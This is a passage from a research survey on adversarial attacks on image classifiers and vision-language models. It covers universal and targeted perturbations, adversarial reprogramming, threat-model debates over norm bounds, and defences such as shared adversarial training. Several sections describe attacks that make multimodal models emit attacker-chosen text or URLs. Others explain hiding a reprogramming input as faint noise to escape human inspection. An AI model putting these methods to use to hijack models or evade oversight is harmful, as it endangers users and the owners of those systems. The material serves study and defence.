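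For a long time, methods that need no real data were clearly weaker. Chaubey and colleagues collected fooling rates on VGG-19 from the original papers: 43.6% for Fast Feature Fool, compared with about 84% for two generators trained on real images. Ask, Acquire and Attack reached 72.8% by making its own training images. It alters random noise until the network assigns it to a class with high confidence, repeats this for every class, and trains a generator on the results. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) starts from random noise and repeatedly cuts regions out of the unfinished perturbation to use as stand-ins for images. Its average fooling rate on ImageNet was higher than that of methods fitted to real data. An attacker who only wants to cause errors therefore no longer seems to lose much by having no data.

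### One target for every input

In a targeted universal attack, the attacker chooses one output t and minimises the average of −log p_t(xᵢ + δ) over the sample. The images again need no labels. The adversarial patch works this way, with "toaster" as t. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) combined the image-by-image procedure for untargeted perturbations with targeted fast gradient sign steps. The resulting perturbations were almost imperceptible.

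For a model that writes text, t can be a whole sentence, and the loss is the cross-entropy summed over its words or word fragments. The attacker can also specify the target as a picture instead of text, as Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They adjust the perturbation until several openly available image encoders give the perturbed images features similar to those of the target picture. They then test whether a different model describes a perturbed image as it would describe the target. On images not used in the fitting, their success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0, both older commercial models.

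### Different outputs for different classes

An attacker may want errors on only some classes, for instance because a classifier that fails on everything soon attracts attention. The obvious approach, fitting the perturbation only to images from those classes, harms the other classes almost as much. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *CD-UAP* on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. A perturbation fitted to five classes lowered accuracy by 63 percentage points on those five and by 54 on the other 95.

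They got better results by telling the optimiser explicitly which classes to leave alone. Their loss has two parts, both based on c, the label that the model gives to the clean image:

- For images from the attacked classes, it is the amount by which the logit of c exceeds the highest other logit, or zero if c is no longer in the lead.
- For images from the spared classes, it is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for c, which is low when the model keeps its original label.

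Because the loss is cut off at zero, an image from an attacked class stops affecting the fit once the model's prediction for it has changed. Without the cut-off, the attacked classes tend to dominate the fit, probably because lowering a well-trained network's top logit is easier than raising it. Half of each batch comes from the attacked classes and half from the spared ones. With this loss, accuracy fell by 49 points on the five attacked classes and 17 on the rest. The attacker needs labels only to sort the images into the two groups and to discard those the model already gets wrong.

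How well an attack can be confined to chosen classes varies a lot. Under an L∞ bound of 15 on ImageNet, an attack on three aircraft classes lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 79 points on those classes and by 16 points on all others. An attack on a group of space-related objects was barely selective, lowering VGG-16's accuracy by 20 points on that group and by 18.5 points on all other classes.

In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also choose the label that images from the attacked class should receive, for example making a classifier label "turn right" signs as "turn left". They add a loss term that raises the chosen label's logit until it exceeds all the others by a set margin. Averaged over ten pairs of classes on two ImageNet classifiers, about 73% of images from the attacked class received the chosen label, as did 14% to 17% of images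 from other classes.

A more ambitious attack assigns a different output to each of several classes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Router* with models that answer questions about images. They put a visible frame, six pixels wide, around every image and optimized it so that the model would answer each class of image with its own chosen sentence. The loss combines cross-entropy on the right sentence with a penalty that applies unless the model's confidence in that sentence exceeds its confidence in the other classes' sentences by a set margin. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced the sentence exactly. On new images, the frame succeeded 93% of the time with two targets on Qwen2.5-VL, 66% with five and 31% with nine. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of pixels. Their test of a smaller perturbation supports this: four corner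 patches with 1,600 pixels in total, against 7,056 for the frame, stopped working entirely on the same model with eight targets.

### A separate label for every image

At the extreme, an attacker can choose a separate output for each image and still use only one perturbation. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) gave each image in a batch a random ImageNet label and fitted one perturbation to all of them by ordinary gradient descent. In batches of up to about 160 images, every image received its assigned label after 200 steps. The attack worked about as well on random noise as on photographs, so it does not seem to depend on what the images show.

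Fort's perturbation works like a lookup table for the images in the batch. The labels were random, so no rule connects them to the images or determines the right label for a new one. Li and colleagues note that such a perturbation is effective only on the images used to fit it. It therefore doesn't meet the usual definition of a universal perturbation, but it shows that one fixed change can produce many different chosen outputs without following any rule.

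### A new task

The counting frame of Elsayed and colleagues also produces different labels for different pictures, but here a rule connects them. To fit it, the attacker needs example pictures, the right answer y for each, and a label mapping h, the rule that turns "three" into "white shark". The attacker then minimises the average of

−log Pr(h(y) | X + P),

plus the penalty on large weights, where X contains the example picture and P is the frame. For counting, the answers cost nothing, because the attacker draws the pictures and knows how many squares each one has. To make the classifier recognise handwritten digits, the attacker needs digits that people have already labelled.

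The attacker doesn't need to know any answers to use the finished frame. They put a new picture inside it, run the classifier and translate the label back into a count. The frame is the same for every picture, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. To get a low loss on thousands of examples, it has to make the network's label depend on the number of squares in the picture. If the fit has captured that rule and not just the examples, the network will also give the right label for pictures whose squares nobody has counted.

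The digits are better evidence of generalisation than the squares. Each counting picture has between one and ten squares on a grid of 16 positions, which allows only 58,650 different pictures. Elsayed and colleagues tested the frame on 100,000 random ones, so many of these had probably also come up during fitting. For the digits, they used separate test images, and Inception v3 was about 97.5% accurate on these, nearly the same as on the training images. Even for the squares, the frame seems unlikely to be acting as a lookup table, because Fort's perturbations reached perfect success only on batches of up to about 160 images.

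A targeted per-image attack could also make the classifier output "white shark" for a picture of three squares. But the attacker would have to count the squares first to choose the target, so the attacker would learn nothing from the label. The attacker would also have to compute a new perturbation for that picture.

### How much the output reveals about the input

Information theory can quantify this difference. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

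Suppose that every scene contains an attacker's patch that always makes the classifier output "toaster". The output then reveals nothing about the scene, so the mutual information between the two is zero bits. Now suppose that a program makes the classifier read handwritten digits without error, and that all ten digits are equally common. The output narrows ten possibilities to one, so it carries log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the digit. With 97.5% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it still carries about 3.1 bits.

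The perturbations of Li and colleagues fall in between. The table below assumes that all classes are equally common and counts only the information carried by the attacker's chosen sentences, treating every failure as a blank:

| Number of targets on Qwen2.5-VL | Success rate | Bits if the attack always worked | Bits at the actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.58 | 1.22 |
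| 4 | 61% | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 66% | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| 9 | 31% | 3.17 | 0.98 |

By this measure, the frame with five targets achieves more than the one with two, although its success rate is much lower. With nine targets, the failures outweigh the gain from having more sentences.

The test has to use new inputs, because Fort's lookup table would score very well on the images used for fitting. It also has to concern a question that the attacker chose, because an ordinary classifier's label already gives information about the input without any perturbation, up to about 10 bits if the classifier uses 1,000 labels equally often. A perturbation that swapped those labels in fixed pairs would have a fooling rate of 100% and lose none of this information. For the counting frame, the test should therefore compare how much information the label gives about the number of squares with and without the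 frame.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing one

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so checking whether an attack produced the chosen one is easy. Success is harder to define for models that write free text. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that reports of universal attacks on vision-language models often use one success rate for both changing the model's answer and making the model produce the content the attacker wanted. They measured the two separately.

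The attack has two steps. The attacker first optimises an image to make a group of two, three or four open models produce a target phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", whichever of 60 harmless questions the user asks. An existing network, AnyAttack, then converts this image into faint noise within an L∞ bound of 16/255, and the attacker adds the same noise to every test image. The experiment used seven phrases, three groups of models and seven photographs or screenshots. Each model in a group answered 15 questions about each image, with and without the noise, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

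| Result | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer changed, by a text-similarity measure | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model acting as judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target, including loosely related words | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Target phrase reproduced word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The attacks changed answers roughly 90 times as often as they produced any trace of the target. The only two exact reproductions were of the web address, on a screenshot of computer code. In a more typical partial success, on a scanned bill, the target phrase asked for a card number and the model described an account number that was not on the bill.

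Both rates are hard to interpret. One of the four models, BLIP-2, accounts for a third of the pairs and repeated the user's question with or without the noise. Liu and Lao treat this as possible evidence of robustness, but the test can't measure resistance to image noise in a model that ignores the image. Without BLIP-2, the share of changed answers rises from 66.4% to 99.5%, and the share with any trace of the target rises to 1.1%. But Liu and Lao report no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so we can't tell from these results how many of the wording changes, if any, would have occurred with random noise too.

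The low rate for chosen content is also partly due to the method. Liu and Lao say one cause is the conversion step. The first image is fitted to the exact phrase, but AnyAttack's network was trained on ordinary photographs and loses much of the detail. The judge may also have missed some successes. When Liu and Lao compared it with a second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which their paper calls a "human" labeller, the judge had overlooked a few borderline cases. Even if there were several times as many successes, the rate would be only a few percent.

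Liu and Lao present their result as a correction to published success rates of 60% to 80%. The result shows that readers can learn little about an attacker's control over the output from such a rate unless they know what counted as a success. It doesn't show that the published rates are wrong. Liu and Lao did not rerun the original attacks, and they acknowledge that many of the high rates measure how often a model gave an answer that its safety training should have prevented. An attack can succeed in that sense without producing any particular phrase.

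A universal perturbation can also make a model output text the attacker has chosen. The 66% and 93% that Li and colleagues report are the rates at which the model reproduced the chosen text exactly on new images. That model was a larger version of one that Liu and Lao tested. Li and colleagues had an easier task than Liu and Lao because they fitted the perturbation directly to the model under attack, used a visible frame instead of faint noise, and always asked the same question, "Describe this image", in their main experiments.

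## Whether a threat model should limit the size of a perturbation

Most researchers use a norm bound, despite the disagreement over them. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls attacks with an L∞ bound "the field-standard threat model". Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018 that in nearly every defence paper they surveyed, the attacker received a random image, could change it by up to ε in some norm, and had to make the classifier mislabel it.

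### The case for a bound

To score an attack on a classifier, a researcher has to know the right label for the altered image. If a bound keeps the change small enough, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the original label still applies. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It lets a computer score any number of attacks without anyone looking at the altered images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose norm-bounded attacks in 2014. They wanted a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones.

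The method covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images. An appendix to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* estimates the fraction for images of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel. If an attacker may change each value by up to 16, about 32 of the 256 values are available at each pixel, so the neighbourhood of one image contains (32/256)^52,441 of all images. The neighbourhoods of 40,152 test images together contain fewer than one in 10^47,000 of all images. (The appendix gives about one in 10^4,500, which does not match its own formula.) Most of the other images look like random noise and have no correct label, but they also include every photograph that is not in the test set.

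A bound also makes results comparable, because defences tested on the same images with the same ε face the same set of attacks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that an attacker with no constraints can usually get past any defence. They consider such attacks more useful as a check on an evaluation than as a realistic threat. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, in which the researcher raises the bound until the attack succeeds on every image. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty and the defence may be weaker than it looks.

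With a bound, it is also possible to prove that a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues define the worst case for an input x as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x),

where C(x) contains every permitted alteration of x, and d measures how far the output moves. A successful attack gives a lower limit on δ*, since the worst case is at least as bad as that attack. A certificate gives an upper limit, by proving that no permitted alteration can do more damage. In the earlier three-point example, an L∞ bound of 0.5 guarantees that point B keeps its label under every permitted perturbation, including those that nobody has tried. Without a bound, there could be no such proof, because a large enough shift flips any point. In practice, the proofs are hard to get for large networks. Most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or need a lot of extra computation, and a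 wide gap remains between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve.

An attacker allowed to make any change can also make a small one, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against a less restricted attacker with the same knowledge. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore call robustness within a norm bound necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

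Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, defends work on small perturbations on different grounds in a separate note in their paper. He considers it useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and thinks it may later matter for security. The main text, however, notes that the best defences simply train the network against the bounded attack itself and do not seem to generalise to other threat models.

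### Bounds that are too loose or too tight

The label argument works only if no permitted change alters the right answer. For example, changing a few pixels can close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and turn it into an 8, and a classifier that still answers "3" is then wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies errors of this kind, in which the model is not sensitive enough. If the bound is loose enough to allow such changes, a defence that keeps the same label for every permitted change must make these errors.

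This has become a practical problem for benchmarks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of norm-bounded attacks, 3 percentage points above the previous record. People also failed to classify many of the altered images that the classifier got wrong. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from images that no longer have a clear label, and the paper calls for attacks that account for this.

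A bound can also exclude changes that don't affect the correct answer. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. People hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms. Two perturbations of the same size can also look very different. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) shows this for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The same total can be a few glaring spots or a faint change across the whole picture, so the paper tests a second limit, on the largest change to any one value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as modelling assumptions for this reason.

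These problems limit the range of ε within which automatic scoring is reliable. The method still works at small ε, where the perturbation does not change the right answer.

### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues ask which actual attacker would have to obey a norm bound. For each of their five levels of freedom, they look for a plausible example:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
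|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input with no change that a person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input with any change that keeps its content | Posting a compromising picture of someone despite an automatic filter, with the person still recognisable |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks or sounds real to a person | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
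| Content-constrained input: anything with the required content or function | Spam that still carries its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Some of the examples need extra assumptions. The voice assistant example assumes that the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud and that the attacker wants to avoid making somebody in the room suspicious. Without such a listener, the attacker could play any noise that works.

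For the first level, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Attackers may well prefer subtle changes, which are easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can try a more visible one or start from a different image.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) offers a possible later case. The attacker alters harmless images so that a safety filter classifies them as unsafe, then posts them online. When other people use the images in their own requests, the service refuses those requests. The paper requires an imperceptible change under a small L∞ bound, because people would stop passing the images on if they noticed the tampering. But these people never see the originals, so the images only have to look ordinary, and the attacker can choose which ones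 to alter. That fits the third level better than the first, although a faint perturbation is a convenient way to keep the images looking ordinary.

### The stop sign and the test set

Papers on defences often justify a bound on perturbation size by describing an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a fallen stop sign. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign down or put a bag over it. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light, from any angle and against every classifier. A subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on the model the car uses. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

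An attacker who has an easier way to reach the goal has no reason to use a subtle perturbation. This argument is weaker when there is no physical object to tamper with, as with a file sent to an online service. For such cases, Gilmer and colleagues rely on a second argument, the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed images until the classifier gets one wrong.

If a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, an attacker who submits 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If a defence against small perturbations raises the error rate to 10%, that chance rises to 88%. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the error rate on clean images, which made this attack easier. Errors on clean images and errors on slightly perturbed images may also be connected. Earlier work by Gilmer and others proved that, for one artificial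 dataset, even a small error rate on random inputs means that most inputs are close to a misclassified one.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much the test-set attack matters. In a subsection of his own, he writes that the total volume of errors is usually irrelevant. He considers it more important for security whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether many models share them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces a single altered image for each original. Together, these images have zero volume in the space of possible images, but the attacker knows exactly where they are. He also thinks that neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack is enough to choose a model, because the right choice depends on how often attackers are present. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model was the better choice,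 despite its lower clean accuracy, only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

By Goodfellow's criteria, a universal perturbation is a more serious weakness than ordinary mistakes. In the test-set attack, the attacker finds an image that the classifier happens to get wrong, whereas a universal perturbation makes the classifier fail repeatedly on most images, without the attacker choosing them. This is a reason to test for universal perturbations, but it doesn't determine how large they should be.

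### Letting people judge the result

Without a size limit, somebody has to decide what an altered image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* sets out rules for a contest in which human judges decide. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers get its code and weights. Attackers may submit any picture, but at least three judges look at each one, and all of them must be certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The bird or bicycle must be complete, unobstructed and real, not a toy or a drawing, and must fill at least half of the image.

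A defence is broken if the judges agree on what even one picture shows and the model confidently gives the opposite answer. The model may abstain on any attack, but the rules require correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images so that it can't abstain on everything. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Like a norm bound, the unambiguity rule guarantees that there is a right answer. It covers far more images but makes scoring slower, and the organisers planned to accept only ten attacks a day from each team. To explain why they did not rely on a fixed list of attacks, they describe a "defence" they wrote for the warm-up round, which used three such attacks. It stopped two of them by adding random noise to the input and rounding the output, but it would not have made the classifier any safer against an attacker who knew about it.

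*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which about a hundred teams altered existing photographs to fool several classifiers. In the final round, five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its quality. Computers scored the earlier rounds, and the organisers included a measure of perceptual distance from the original to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet.

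The rules set no norm bound, but the winning team searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation that worked, trying sizes from 4 to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. The runner-up had the lowest success rates of the top five teams in both earlier rounds, but did well in the final because its images looked good. When judges reward image quality, attackers have a reason to keep their changes small even if the rules don't require it.

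Fazlija and colleagues tested more rigorously whether people can tell altered images from real ones. Each participant first had to pass a test of colour vision and show that they could spot typical alterations. They then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). For an attack to pass, its images had to receive an average rating within 0.2 points of the real ones. Fazlija and colleagues used a statistical test of equivalence here, because failing to find a difference would not have shown that there was none. Three of the attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator:

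| Attack | Method | Images that fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

AdvPP had the smallest gap, at 1.1 points, which was still more than five times the permitted difference. It was also the least successful attack against the classifier. The most successful, NCF, produced the images that people found most obviously altered. The classifier had been trained against small perturbations, which may have forced the attackers to make larger changes than usual. cAdv is the recolouring attack by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, whose blue road example appeared earlier.

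Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the participants' judgements. A ranking that combined eight of these measures put NCF first. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled 95% of NCF's images as altered but only 29% of AdvPP's. Using GPT-4o cost up to about $4.90 per attack, compared with £215 for a study with people.

The result weakens claims that these attacks go unnoticed. It is less relevant to whether they are dangerous, because the participants were looking for alterations and rated only how real a picture seemed, not what it showed. The illegal boxing stream, for example, can be visibly altered as long as viewers can follow the fight. Yet Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires it to look unmodified. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires only that it keep the original's meaning, which is closer to what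 an attacker on Gilmer and colleagues' second level needs.

### Whether the right answer depends on the input

Rando and colleagues distinguish requirements that depend on the input from those that should hold for every input, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement. The correct label for an image depends on whether it shows, for example, a cat or a dog. But a customer-service chatbot should never reveal another customer's password, whatever the user types.

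A similarity limit keeps the right answer fixed while the attacker changes the input. This is useful when the right answer depends on the input, but not when a property should hold for every input, because then there is no original answer to preserve. For example, an attack that reveals a password is just as serious if the attacker's text resembles nothing anyone has written before. Researchers who study the safety of language models therefore almost always allow any input.

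Rando and colleagues accept the reason but think that it has made the research worse. Their complaint is that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate:

- **Defining them.** The usual goal is to make a model produce something harmful, and there is no formal definition of harm. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets a harmful output but has exposed no new weakness.
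- **Solving them.** Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient as easily as with pixel values. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do. Defenders therefore can't search for the worst case and train against it, and without a bounded set of attacks, they have little hope of a certificate.
- **Evaluating them.** Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and a defence that filters outputs in a similar way to the judge can get a near-perfect score without being much safer. Companies also change their models without notice, so others often can't repeat a test.

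They point out that robustness to small pixel changes is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on a problem that precise, there is little hope for vaguer ones. They still see value in demonstrating real attacks on deployed systems when the harm is clear, but want researchers to state in their papers whether their goal is security or scientific understanding.

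Rando and colleagues also discuss two objections to their position. One is that the work has become harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. The other is that a rule against ever producing certain outputs should be easier to enforce than correct labels for every image. They reply to the second that an attacker can often split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, so a developer can't easily check that the model never reveals the information. Schwinn and colleagues, who share most of Rando and colleagues' concerns, mention another risk of simplified problems: defences that do well against norm-bounded attacks can fail when an attacker just changes an image's colours.

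The difficulties in studying harmful output probably come mainly from the vagueness of "harmful", not from the missing size limit. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attacker may try any text, but success is easy to check because the model either reveals the key or does not. The bird-or-bicycle contest also has no size limit but has a clear criterion for success. A bound on the attacker's text would make attacks easier to compare, but researchers would still need to decide which outputs count as harmful.

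### Reprogramming has no original to preserve

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker supplies the whole input. The attacker doesn't have to keep a photograph recognisable, and no one else needs to look at the result. Elsayed and colleagues therefore write that the size of the perturbation "need not be constrained". A limit on the distance from an original would serve no purpose, because a picture of white squares in a coloured frame has no correct ImageNet label to preserve.

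The perturbation needs to preserve only the data for the new task, in a form that the network can use. Elsayed and colleagues left the middle of the frame empty so that readers could see what the program does, but they note that the method does not require this, so the program could also cover the squares.

Reprogramming does not fit neatly into either category of Rando and colleagues' distinction. The owner of the classifier wants a rule that holds for every input, for example that nobody may use the service for unauthorised work. Elsayed and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses an online photo service to solve CAPTCHAs. But the violation is not visible in the output, as a leaked password would be, because "white shark" is an ordinary answer from an ImageNet classifier. To detect the misuse, the owner would have to look at the inputs or the pattern of requests.

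An attacker who expects such a check has a reason to hide the program. Elsayed and colleagues did this by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, scaling both the digits and the program down to faint noise, and adding them to an ordinary photograph. The classifier still classified the digits, though less accurately. A size limit makes sense here only as a condition for getting past an inspector. The attacker could have used any other photograph, so preserving this one's label has no value in itself.

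### Replacing the cat with a dog

A common objection to unbounded attacks is that they are trivial. An attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier will label it a dog. Rando and colleagues agree that this attack is not interesting and see it as the reason researchers adopted a norm bound for images.

But the swap fails as an attack whenever the classifier is scored on labeling the new picture correctly. The classifier was shown a dog and labeled it "dog", which is correct. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, an attacker who submits a clear picture of a bicycle gains nothing if the model labels it "bicycle". The swap counts as a success only if the scoring keeps the old label after the content has changed. Both a norm bound and human judges prevent that mistake.

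Unbounded attacks can be trivial in other ways, and each needs its own rule. A patch for "toaster" would be uninteresting if it worked only by showing a toaster. Brown and colleagues ruled this out with their control picture. A limit on area stops an attacker from painting over the whole image. With the counting frame, the attacker can't cheat by counting the squares first, because a universal frame has to be fixed before the attacker sees the new picture.

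The objection is weakest for properties that should hold for every input. For example, a chatbot should not reveal passwords in response to any text, and there may be no text that makes it do so. A developer therefore learns something new from a successful attack, even if the attacker could submit any text. By contrast, a classifier with 1,000 labels is supposed to assign each label to some picture, so an attacker who can submit any picture can always get the label "dog".

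### Limits other than size

A threat model without a norm bound can contain other limits. Their meaning depends on whether there is an original to preserve:

| Limit | Attack on an existing image | Reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A person must still see the cat | The network must still be able to use the new task's data |
| Area | The rest of the scene stays visible | Rarely matters, as long as the data fits |
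| Number of queries | Restricts trial and error | Also limits how much work the attacker gets from the model |
| Physical realisability | The pattern must survive printing and photography | Matters only if the input passes through a camera |
| Human review | Someone may notice the pattern or the wrong answer | Someone may notice the strange inputs |

A limit on queries is realistic when the owner of the system can enforce it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban users the first time they upload forbidden material, which would leave almost no room for trial and error. The owner cannot limit what attackers compute on their own machines. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects limits on computation on the grounds that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A query limit is also weak protection against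 universal perturbations, because an attacker can fit one offline to a copy of the model or a similar one, and it may then work on the first attempt. A query limit restricts reprogramming more, because the attacker needs another query for every new picture.

Human review can stop an attack even if its perturbation is small enough to satisfy any norm bound. One suggested attack alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A bank employee who compares the image with the transaction will notice the discrepancy, and the bank will reverse the payment. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that ordinary forgery might suit the criminal better. Similarly, a driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but anyone wrongly fined can contest the fine, and a person will then check the photograph. A clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would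 defeat both the camera and the reviewer.

Owners can also add checks outside the model. A voice assistant could notify its user whenever it receives a command, and some phones check a face's depth and heat as well as its image. Without such checks, attackers have little reason to keep a perturbation small. Brown and colleagues point out that many models run without anyone looking at each input, and that people who do notice a patch may not understand its purpose and may mistake it for art.

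## What tests of defences and reports of real attacks show about large perturbations

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones. They used the leading defence for MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its developers had trained the classifier to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel (an L∞ bound), on a scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had failed to break it within that bound. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the bound and required only that the image still clearly show the original digit.

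Their first attack changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7. It could give these pixels any value, and it reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Their second attack drew a line at a random angle over the picture and tried new lines until one caused an error. It took a median of 6 queries and did not require the classifier's weights, architecture or training data.

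The background changes were large in every norm. A bound loose enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so a developer could not defend against them just by raising ε. But the result comes from one classifier on very simple pictures, and the attacks were not universal, since each picture got its own change. The size of the changes also may not fully explain the failure, because other researchers had already fooled the same classifier with small perturbations measured in a different norm.

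### Adversarial training against universal perturbations

The MNIST defence used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network at every training step and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Universal perturbations make this take a lot of compute, because fitting each one requires many images and steps, and the best one changes whenever the network's weights change.

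To save computation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations in advance, then trained the classifier VGG-F for five more passes through its data, adding one of them to each image half of the time. A new perturbation fitted to the retrained network, again with an L∞ bound of 10, had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that networks trained this way overfit to the fixed perturbations.

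Their own method starts from ordinary adversarial training, with a separate perturbation for each image. If Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, then

max over δ in Δ of E[L(f(x + δ), y)] ≤ E[max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)].

The left side is the highest average loss that one universal perturbation can cause. The right side is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image. That attacker could always pick the same perturbation for every image, so the right side can't be lower than the left. Keeping the right side low therefore keeps the left side low too. But Δ is the same on both sides, so the inequality doesn't guarantee anything about perturbations larger than those used in training.

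Shared adversarial training brings the two sides closer together. The developer divides each training batch into groups, finds one perturbation per group that raises the group's average loss, and trains the network on the result. With groups of one image, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups make the perturbations more like universal ones, at essentially the same computing cost. Mummadi and colleagues then searched for the smallest L∞ size, on the 0-to-255 scale, at which one perturbation caused errors on 75% of images:

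| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger version | 90% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, undefended | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, shared adversarial training | No loss | 15.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, stronger version | 72.7% | 25.6 |

The network in the last row was trained on perturbations of size 10, so some of its robustness carried over to larger ones. The effect was stronger for a street-scene attack like that of Poursaeed and colleagues, in which one perturbation has to produce a fixed map of labels. Getting 95% of the pixels labelled as intended took a perturbation of size 19.9 on the undefended network, 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training with perturbations of size 8, and 111.7 after shared adversarial training with perturbations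 of size 30. These sizes are upper limits on the smallest perturbation needed, because a better search might find a smaller one that works.

Shared training gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training against attacks on single scenes, where per-image perturbations needed a size of only 5.9 compared with 11. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a per-image perturbation can erase features such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to add strong patterns from the target scene instead, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be. Shared training makes the network better at ignoring added patterns, but not at coping with erased features.

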